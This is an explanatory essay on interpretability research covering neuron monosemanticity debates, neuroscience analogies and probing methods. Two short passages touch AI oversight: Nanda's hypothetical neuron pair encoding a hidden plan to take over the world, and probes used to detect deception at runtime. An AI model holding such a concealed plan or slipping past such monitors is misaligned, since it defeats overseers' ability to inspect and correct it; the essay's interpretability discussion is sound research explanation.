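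One comparison holds the network fixed. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. Better training can't explain it either, because the network is the same. The change must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both, and the two percentages don't show how much comes from each.

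### How much do weak activations matter?

The November 2026 papers make the dispute less dependent on opinion. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines whether a model needs its weak activations. If it doesn't, a description of only a neuron's strong activations leaves out little that matters.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For every token, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, perplexity would rise from about 7.4 to 7.8. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3%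 of its activations on the positive side and the bottom 3% on the negative side.

So for this model, the objection about weak activations loses much of its force. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the experiment more widely and found that the model could still rely on many of its neurons. Tigges and colleagues had left intact Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. When the shared expert's neurons are counted, the share kept rises from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

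They then measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models needed. In each of the four model families without experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
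| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a reader would have to read 286,000 labels for a single token in the largest Gemma.

Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, its neurons will fire mostly on code, even if they would fire just as much on poetry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. They haven't yet run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

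None of this settles whether a neuron's strong activations have one meaning. Superposition works best when features are rare, so a neuron that carried several unrelated rare features would also be mostly inactive and occasionally fire strongly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. This is a reason to trace computations through neurons directly, but a neuron in a sparse basis could still have several meanings.

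### Testing a description by its predictions

To find out what the strong activations mean, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons make a given neuron fire and which later neurons use its output. They sorted the cases into modes, which are distinct ways the neuron takes part in the network's computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the rest, and the others had only a few modes that mattered. For instance, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

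AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
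- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests answer the complaint about a loose standard, because a description can now fail. But telling matching passages from random text is the easier test. A judge told only that the Colorado neuron has something to do with American places would correctly reject most random passages, so the 95% result doesn't show that the description is precise. A harder test would use passages that almost fit, such as ones about Utah. The 73% result is more informative, because it depends on predicting the activation's strength correctly at each token and is measured by the model's own output. It also means that the descriptions miss about a quarter of what could be restored, even in the range of strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe.

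The tests also don't require a neuron to have one meaning. A description that read "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" could do well on all three. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim that a short description can cover the few meanings a neuron has. This is weaker than saying that each neuron stands for one thing, but it may be enough for somebody who wants to read the network. A direct test of Cammarata's 90% would have independent people label the same neurons under a fixed standard. In late November, inneratom-ai said they were preparing a labelling study to test the claim.

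### What a neuron writes

Most of this debate is about what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires.

A neuron's output is much more constrained than its input. Many different inputs can activate it, but it always adds the same list of weights multiplied by its activation. It can therefore only add more or less of one direction, or of the opposite direction when its activation is negative.

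One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks as arbitrary as one that fires on cats and cars. An automatically written description of when it fires doesn't mention the name, because the model is about to write "John" and hasn't just read it.

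A fixed direction could still carry two unrelated concepts at once, just as (−0.5, 0.87) and (1, 0) add up to a single vector in the earlier example. Shone and Dunlap checked for this with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a direction into words from the model's vocabulary. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This finding addresses an older argument against neurons, which was that each layer might represent the same concept differently.

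This approach avoids some of the argument over what counts as one thing. Nobody has to decide whether a password cracker and an evangelist are related, since the neuron does the same thing for both. But the answer still depends on how outputs are counted. The John neuron has one output if we count words and two if we count people. And because the lens lists words, it is a better guide to neurons that push the model towards particular words than to ones whose effect has no obvious word, such as keeping track of how deeply a sentence is nested.

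The 1% and Cammarata's 2% to 4% therefore measure different things. A neuron that fires for five unrelated reasons but always adds "John" would be polysemantic by its inputs and clean by its output. Someone using a neuron as a detector needs to know everything that activates it, while for steering a model it is more useful to know what the neuron adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried both uses. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than keyword searches.

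### Neurons in combination

Even a complete set of correct labels might not explain what a model is doing. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be accurate, but someone reading them would not learn about the plan. One MLP block of Llama 3.3 70B has 28,672 neurons, which form about 411 million pairs, and groups of three and connections between layers add more combinations.

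Some evidence suggests that combinations of neurons can also be easier to read than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with the directions along which its activations vary most. The directions gave more complete explanations, which people also found easier to understand. This result may not carry over to language models, where the directions of greatest variation are often not the ones the model relies on.

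The November papers only partly answer this objection. Tigges and colleagues include a neuron's connections in its description, so they would notice a second role if it occurred in the text they examined and had a clear effect there. Shone and Dunlap, who studied how models recall facts, usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which confirms that facts are spread across many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still follow how the model recalled it. Neither result rules out a combination that appears only in rare situations, which is the case Nanda is worried about.

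Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two harsher responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Potts's first point is harder to defend now that Tigges and colleagues have published their measurements. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts the neuron poles that have one recognisable job, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Researchers could know the job of nearly every neuron pole and still be unable to explain how the network combines them to produce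 its output.

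## Is it like reading signals from a brain?

Neuroscientists have spent more than a century trying to work out what large numbers of connected cells are doing. Researchers who study neural networks have borrowed some of their methods and much of their vocabulary, including the word "neuron". Both groups want to understand what recorded signals mean, but for neuroscientists, obtaining the signals is a large part of the work.

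### From a living cell to a readable result

Brain cells signal to each other with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode in the tissue picks up the spikes of the few cells next to its tip, along with a background hum from cells further away. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe what happens next in an implant that turns a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text:

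1. Each of 256 electrodes measures the voltage 30,000 times a second.
2. A filter keeps only the fluctuations between 250 and 5,000 cycles per second, the range in which spikes show up.
3. The software counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses −4.5 times that electrode's root mean square.
4. It adds up the spikes in intervals of 20 milliseconds to get a firing rate, so two spikes in an interval make 100 per second. It also measures the power of the filtered signal.
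5. A decoder, in this case a transformer, turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English, and language models turn the sounds into words.

This system counts spikes per electrode rather than per cell. To find out which cell fired, researchers use spike sorting, which groups spikes by their shape. The shape depends partly on the cell's form and its distance from the electrode. In *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting*, Ardelean and Portase (2025) compare the task to following one person's words at a crowded party. In an example from *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, one electrode in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and sorting showed that they came from several sources.

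*A novel and fully automatic spike-sorting implementation with variable number of features* notes that neighbouring cells in the human hippocampus can fire for unrelated concepts. If researchers mistake two such cells for one when sorting spikes, they will think they have found a single cell that responds to unrelated concepts, much like a polysemantic neuron. This mistake can't happen in an artificial network, because each neuron's activation is recorded separately.

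Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) avoids surgery but gives a much less direct signal. Active brain tissue draws in extra oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects this change, which peaks about five seconds after the activity. Each measurement covers a block of tissue a few millimetres wide that holds hundreds of thousands of cells. Suppose half the cells in a block speed up from 5 to 10 spikes a second while the other half slow down from 10 to 5. The average stays at 7.5, so the scan may show no change even though every cell has changed. A scan also covers so many blocks that some can appear active by chance if the analysis doesn't correct for their number, as happened in a scan of a dead salmon.

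A neural network requires none of this work. A researcher with a copy of Llama 3.3 70B can save all 2.3 million neuron activations for a token, and running the same text again gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences. The downloaded files also contain the weights between neurons, and the researcher can change any value to see what happens. Nobody can do this with a whole human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. When a company keeps a model's weights private, only its own staff have this access, but they face no technical obstacle. Better measurement therefore won't make activations easier to read.

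### A computer chip with nothing left to measure

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether perfect measurements are enough to understand a system. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check every result against the right answer.

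Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it running Atari games. The simulation gave the state of every transistor and wire at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

One of their methods was lesioning, which in neuroscience means damaging part of a brain. They locked each transistor in the "on" position in turn and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so it would be a mistake to call one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor",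 even if damaging it stops only Donkey Kong.

Next, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors followed the brightness closely, although they knew that the ones they picked out had no direct role in setting it. They also averaged the activity over regions of the chip, roughly as fMRI does with a brain, and found rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only a by-product of the computation.

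They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

So the methods found information that the chip encoded, such as the clock, and parts that it used, such as the transistors it couldn't start without. But they didn't show what it computed. Nobody could have worked out from the results what a student of electrical engineering learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit carry it out on numbers held in registers.

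Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a microprocessor. The chip runs every program on the same few circuits, whereas brain areas may be more specialised, in which case lesions would reveal more about them. Jonas and Kording answer that specialisation in the brain may be partly an illusion, and that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. For example, the chip has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

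A more serious weakness is that "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" only observed the chip starting three games, and judged each damaged chip by whether a picture appeared. The researchers accept that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. The study is therefore good evidence against applying these methods without a hypothesis about the computation, but weaker evidence against the methods themselves.

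Researchers who study neural networks can follow this advice, since they can choose the inputs and run as many as they like. But they usually have no right answer to check their conclusions against. An electrical engineer who knows a chip's design could correct anyone who claimed to have found a Donkey Kong transistor. No engineer designed the circuits inside Llama, so a similar mistake about one of its neurons could go unnoticed for years.

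### One cell or many?

Neuroscientists have also argued over whether each neuron stands for one thing. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired for many photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for those of other people. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. Neuroscientists now call these concept cells, and they are about the closest thing in a brain to a neuron with one clear label.

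The labels are less certain than they look because researchers had time to show a patient only about a hundred pictures in a session, so they couldn't test a cell on everything else the patient knew. The Aniston cell also turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. It could represent a mixture of two people or one television series, and Cammarata and Nanda disagree over the same kind of question. But with a network, researchers can search billions of tokens for other things that make the neuron fire.

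In other parts of the brain, many cells have no obvious label. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analyzed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures. Many cells showed nonlinear mixed selectivity, which means they responded to combinations, such as a certain picture during a certain task, in ways that adding up their separate responses to the picture and the task could not explain.

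A small example shows why this mixing could be useful. Suppose cell A is 1 when the picture is a flower and 0 otherwise, and cell B is 1 when the task is recall and 0 otherwise. The monkey should press a lever when A and B are equal. No weighted sum of A and B, with any cut-off, separates the cases where it should press from those where it shouldn't. If a third cell, M, is 1 when A and B are both 1 and 0 otherwise, then 1 − A − B + 2M is 1 when the monkey should press and 0 when it shouldn't. In the recordings, cells mixed the variables in fewer distinct ways when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied on the mixing.

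Superposition and mixed selectivity can both produce a cell that responds to several things, but for opposite reasons. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. With mixed selectivity, a brain spreads a few variables over many cells, so that a cell receiving their signals can pick out almost any combination of the variables with a simple sum. MLP blocks are also well suited to this, because they have more neurons than the residual stream has numbers, and each neuron applies a nonlinear rule. Some hard-to-label neurons may respond to useful combinations of this kind.

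Partly because of such results, many neuroscientists have moved from studying single cells to studying populations of them. Saxena and Cunningham's *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019) discusses the case for treating the population as the basic unit of computation. Researchers treat the firing rates of hundreds of cells as one point in a space with an axis for each cell, then look for meaningful directions in that space. Interpretability researchers do the same with the residual stream. Studying populations isn't a complete solution, though, since analyzing all the chip's transistors together revealed its clock but brought researchers no closer to finding the adders.

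### Decoding speech without understanding it

Speech implants are an impressive example of reading signals from a brain. In 2023, Willett and colleagues reported results from the implant of Pat Bennett, who had lost clear speech to ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles. According to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*, she attempted 260 to 480 sentences in each of about 25 training sessions, or about 6,500 to 12,000 in total. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives the error rates for her system and for one that Card and colleagues described in 2024.

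In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine speaking instead of trying to speak. They trained decoders on up to an hour of imagined speech, combined with older recordings of attempted speech.

| Year | What the users did | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tried to speak | 50 | 9.1% |
| 2023 | Tried to speak | 125,000 | 23.8% |
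| 2024 | Tried to speak | 125,000 | 2.5% |
| 2025 | Imagined speaking | 50 | 14% to 33% |
| 2025 | Imagined speaking | 125,000 | 26% to 54% |
| 2026 | Tried to speak | 125,000 | 0.8% |

The last row comes from the 2026 study by Card and colleagues, in which the man repeated sentences from a screen. He now needs 0 to 20 calibration sentences a day, because the decoder has trained on his earlier recordings and keeps adjusting while he uses it.

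He also used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, and it decoded 53.3% of his 183,060 sentences perfectly. If the decoder got 0.8% of words wrong and the errors were independent, about nine in ten sentences should have been perfect, given their average length of about eleven words. The gap probably comes partly from the older, less accurate decoder he used for most of that time, and partly from his switch to mouthing words silently, which tired him less but was harder to decode. In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that a woman with a fully implanted device had also produced speech in real time, choosing her own words.

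None of these teams had to understand how a brain produces speech. To train a decoder, researchers need recordings and the sentences the person was trying to say. Training finds weights that map the recordings to the sentences, even if nobody knows why those weights work. Probes on a network's activations work the same way, so researchers need controls to interpret their scores.

Some of the accuracy also comes from language models, which choose likely words to fit the decoded sounds. A sentence can therefore be fluent and still wrong. The man rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as only mostly correct. Someone reading the screen can't tell which words come more from his brain and which more from the language model.

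Successful decoding also doesn't reveal what a brain region is for. The man's electrodes were in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, but Card and colleagues could also decode imagined hand movements from it. He moved a cursor about as well as people whose electrodes were in the hand area. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing speech can set off an implant by mistake. A region can encode several things at once, and a decoder doesn't show which of them the brain uses there.

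To find that out, neuroscientists have to look at what happens when the region changes. Live Science's *New study rewrites the role of a major speech hub* describes how researchers did this for Wernicke's area, which neuroscientists had mostly linked to understanding speech. In recordings from 28 people, they found cells there that fired about a quarter of a second before the person spoke. The firing could have been a by-product, so they examined hundreds of people who had surgery for brain tumors. Those with damage to the area were much more likely to have trouble speaking afterwards. The researchers also stimulated the area in 13 people.

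The study came out in November 2026, about 150 years after the question arose. By then, implants in the motor cortex had been turning attempted speech into text with few errors for two years, but the question was still unanswered.

### Damaged language models and stroke patients

Also in November 2026, the journal *Patterns* published a study in which researchers damaged a language model and compared its mistakes with those of stroke patients. The method and figures below come from a February preprint, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026).

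Fridriksson and colleagues used tests that clinicians give to people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In one test, 214 patients named pictures, and in the other, 184 completed sentences. Software sorted the errors into types, such as errors of meaning (calling a sheep a "goat") and errors of sound (calling it a "sheeb"). For each of 24 brain regions involved in language, the researchers then fitted an equation that uses a patient's mix of errors to predict how much of the region the stroke had damaged. Even for the best-predicted region, the errors explained only 26% of the variation in damage.

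The model had 13 billion parameters and could take pictures as input. Fridriksson and colleagues damaged one layer at a time by multiplying some of its weights by one plus a random number. If that number were 0.3, a weight of 2 would become 2.6. They gave the damaged model the same tests and put its mix of errors into the equations, which predicted a pattern of brain damage as they would for a patient. Then they compared the prediction with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most like the model's.

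The prediction fitted these five patients better than random groups of five in 67.1% of 1,987 cases on the naming test and 68.3% of 2,228 cases on sentence completion. If the errors made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. However, the average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

These percentages are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. The equations came from the same patients, so they already link each mix of errors to the damage typical of people who make them. Given a random mix of errors, the equations would probably still predict damage like that of the patients with the most similar mix. Comparing the result with predictions for random mixes could rule this out in a way that comparing it with random patients can't.

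When the model mostly made errors of meaning, the equations pointed to brain regions that deal with meaning, but Fridriksson and colleagues say this pattern could come from the patients' data and not from the model. According to Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, Fridriksson describes the result as a match between patterns of failure, not between structures. He and one of his co-authors have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

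Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared the symptoms more directly in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They set weights to zero in five models of about a billion parameters each and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. The models got stuck in repetitive loops in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% of samples from a database of speech by people with and without aphasia. Trouble finding words appeared in only 0.3% of the models' outputs, compared with 22.2% of the human samples.

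Some of the loops may have occurred because Roll and colleagues always picked the most likely token when generating text. But the symptoms also combined differently in models and in people. In a smaller set that speech specialists had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model samples did.

Other researchers have found closer matches by searching for them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disables a model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, one at a time. A classifier rates how much each resulting text resembles a chosen type of aphasia. The highest-rated heads are then disabled together, with more added until the classifier's probability for that type passes 50%. This worked in 38 of 42 settings. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*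 (2026) reports damage that reproduced the complete error patterns of individual patients. The main exception was errors that are real words and sound like the right one, which were much rarer in the model than in the patients.

A model can be damaged in so many ways that a search can find some that produce quite specific errors. These results therefore show that a damaged model can fail like a patient, but those of Roll and colleagues suggest that it usually doesn't. Fridriksson and colleagues point out that people assemble words from sounds, while language models build text from tokens. This plausibly explains the shortage of sound errors, since a model that never puts sounds together has little opportunity to turn "sheep" into "sheeb".

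### Units that need not resemble cells

The comparison with brains is most helpful for designing experiments. Neuroscientists have learned that a cell can respond to a stimulus without contributing to the behavior being studied, and that damage to one region can disturb another. Researchers can apply both lessons more cleanly to networks, because a network's weights don't change after an ablation, whereas a patient's brain may reorganize after a stroke.

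The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to read. A brain cell is a physical object with a membrane around it, and it either sends a spike or doesn't, so a researcher has good reason to record spikes cell by cell, whatever they mean. Coordinate 300 of a residual stream has no such boundary. Engineers can rotate the stream's axes without changing the model's answers, but they couldn't do the equivalent to a brain.

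MLP neurons loosely resemble brain cells. Their activations can be negative, while a cell can't fire fewer than zero times. A cell's response also depends on its recent activity, but an MLP neuron stores nothing about its activation at the previous token. A network's counterpart to a concept cell could be a single neuron, a direction in the residual stream, or a group of neurons spread over several layers.

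Brains and language models may also organise the same information differently. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an fMRI study that suggests they do so for sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A researcher who searched a model's activations for the brain's way of recording who bit whom could therefore find nothing, even if the model recorded it in another way.

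## What can a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, show?

A researcher can use a probe to test whether a model records who bit whom in a sentence, even without knowing what form the record takes. They collect sentences, label each one with the right answer, and train the probe to predict the labels from the model's activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations encode the property. Companies also use probes, which need little compute, to check for dangerous requests or signs of deception while a model is running.

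### Training a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a property, and collect inputs that have it and inputs that don't.
2. Label each input.
3. Run the network on all the inputs and save the activations at one layer, usually the residual stream at one token or its average over several.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation, leaving the network's own weights alone.
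5. Test the classifier on inputs that it didn't see in training, preferably of a different kind, such as news reports if it trained on novels.

Most probes are linear, meaning they measure the activation along one direction and compare the result with a threshold. The simplest way to choose the direction is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other.

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. Two inputs of class A give (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two of class B give (1, 3) and (1, 5). The class averages are (3, 1) and (1, 4), so the difference of means is (2, −3). The probe scores an activation by taking its dot product with this difference. The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages, (2, 2.5), which is 2 × 2 − 3 × 2.5 = −3.5. A new activation (3, 2) scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0, which is above −3.5, so the probe puts it in class A.

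The other common method is logistic regression, which gives a probability instead of a yes or no:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights, w·x is their dot product, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. With w = (2, −3) and b = 3.5, the activation (3, 2) has a 97% probability of being in class A. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). When the classes don't overlap, doubling w and b always lowers the cross-entropy, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights.

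The direction a probe finds depends on the method as well as on the network. With a very light penalty on w, logistic regression on the same four points settles near the direction (1, −2), because the two points closest to the other class, (2, 1) and (1, 3), affect the result most. It puts the activation (5, 4) in class B, while the difference of means puts it in class A. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists five methods for extracting a direction from labelled examples.

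What a probe shows also depends on how the researcher defines the classes. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail. In training, moments up to 20 steps before a failure counted as positive examples, moments more than 60 steps before it counted as negative, and those in between were left out. The published evaluation used a cut-off of 15 steps, so it tested the probe on a slightly different property from the one the probe had learned.

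### A probe can learn the task by itself

High accuracy on the training data can mean very little, because a linear probe can fit even arbitrary labels if there are few enough examples. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points however someone labels them, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. The same is true in d dimensions of d + 1 points that don't all lie in a flat space with fewer dimensions. A linear probe has d weights and one constant, so requiring w·x + b to equal 1 for one class and −1 for the other gives d + 1 equations with d + 1 unknowns, which always have a solution for such points.

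The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B is 8,192 numbers wide, so a linear probe trained on it could fit 8,193 sentences perfectly even if their labels were set by coin flips. With twice as many sentences, it could still fit half of all possible labellings.

Testing on new sentences exposes this kind of fitting, because coin flips can't be predicted. But it doesn't expose a probe that memorises words. If the activations merely identify the word "cat", a probe can learn from its training labels that "cat" is a noun and answer correctly whenever the word recurs. The probe would then be getting only the word's identity from the network, and the grammar from the researcher's labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

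"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" pairs each probe's real task with a control task that can be solved only by memorising. The paper studies ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

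| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. Considering selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones, could also change which layer looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes each word easier to identify.

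*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a real tagger must handle words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task gives each word one fixed tag. The best solution is then pure memorisation, which makes the task an odd baseline for grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model to do the tagging itself. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests showed the opposite. Selectivity is therefore more useful for identifying suspect probes than for ranking probes.

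Researchers still use control tasks, but choose the random labels to match the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned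 more than position.

### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe performs, but not how much training data or how large a probe was needed to reach that performance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by treating probing as a problem of sending labels. Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels. She has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

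Alice starts by sending 0.1% of the labels without using a probe, which takes about 5.5 bits per label when there are 45 tags. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on these labels. Sending a label to which the probe gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits if p is 0.9. They retrain the probes after each batch, and most batches double the amount of data sent so far. If the activations make the property easy to find, the probe becomes accurate early and the total number of bits stays small. Random tags take more bits because the probe can't predict a word's tag until it has been trained on that word.

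Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the same control task. Without a probe, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits to describe. With a probe on the first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, although the probe's accuracy was fairly similar on both (97.5% and 91.9%). A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits.

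The difference matters most for the word vectors that ELMo starts from, before it uses any context. There, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which wrongly suggests that the vectors encode the random tags better. But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes and shapes of probe on these vectors. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the probes, while ranking them by description length gave the right order for all ten.

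### An activation cannot hold more information than the input

A network computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain any information about a property that the input doesn't. This is the data processing inequality. If X is the input, Y is the property and t is any calculation, then I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. The inequality holds even for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which doesn't contain the word "Paris", because mutual information measures what an ideal reader could work out with unlimited time and full knowledge of how every possible text relates to its answer.

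Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal reader with a limited one. They choose a family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes. H(Y|X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

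Computation can increase usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the decrypted one, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it.

The monkeys' lever task from the previous section, where the answer depends on whether A and B are equal, gives a numerical example. If all four combinations are equally common, an ideal reader who sees A and B gains 1 bit, the full information about the answer. A linear probe gains 0 bits, because it can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50% every time. If a layer adds the mixed neuron M, the probe gains the full bit. The layer adds no information, but it combines A and B in a way that the linear probe can't.

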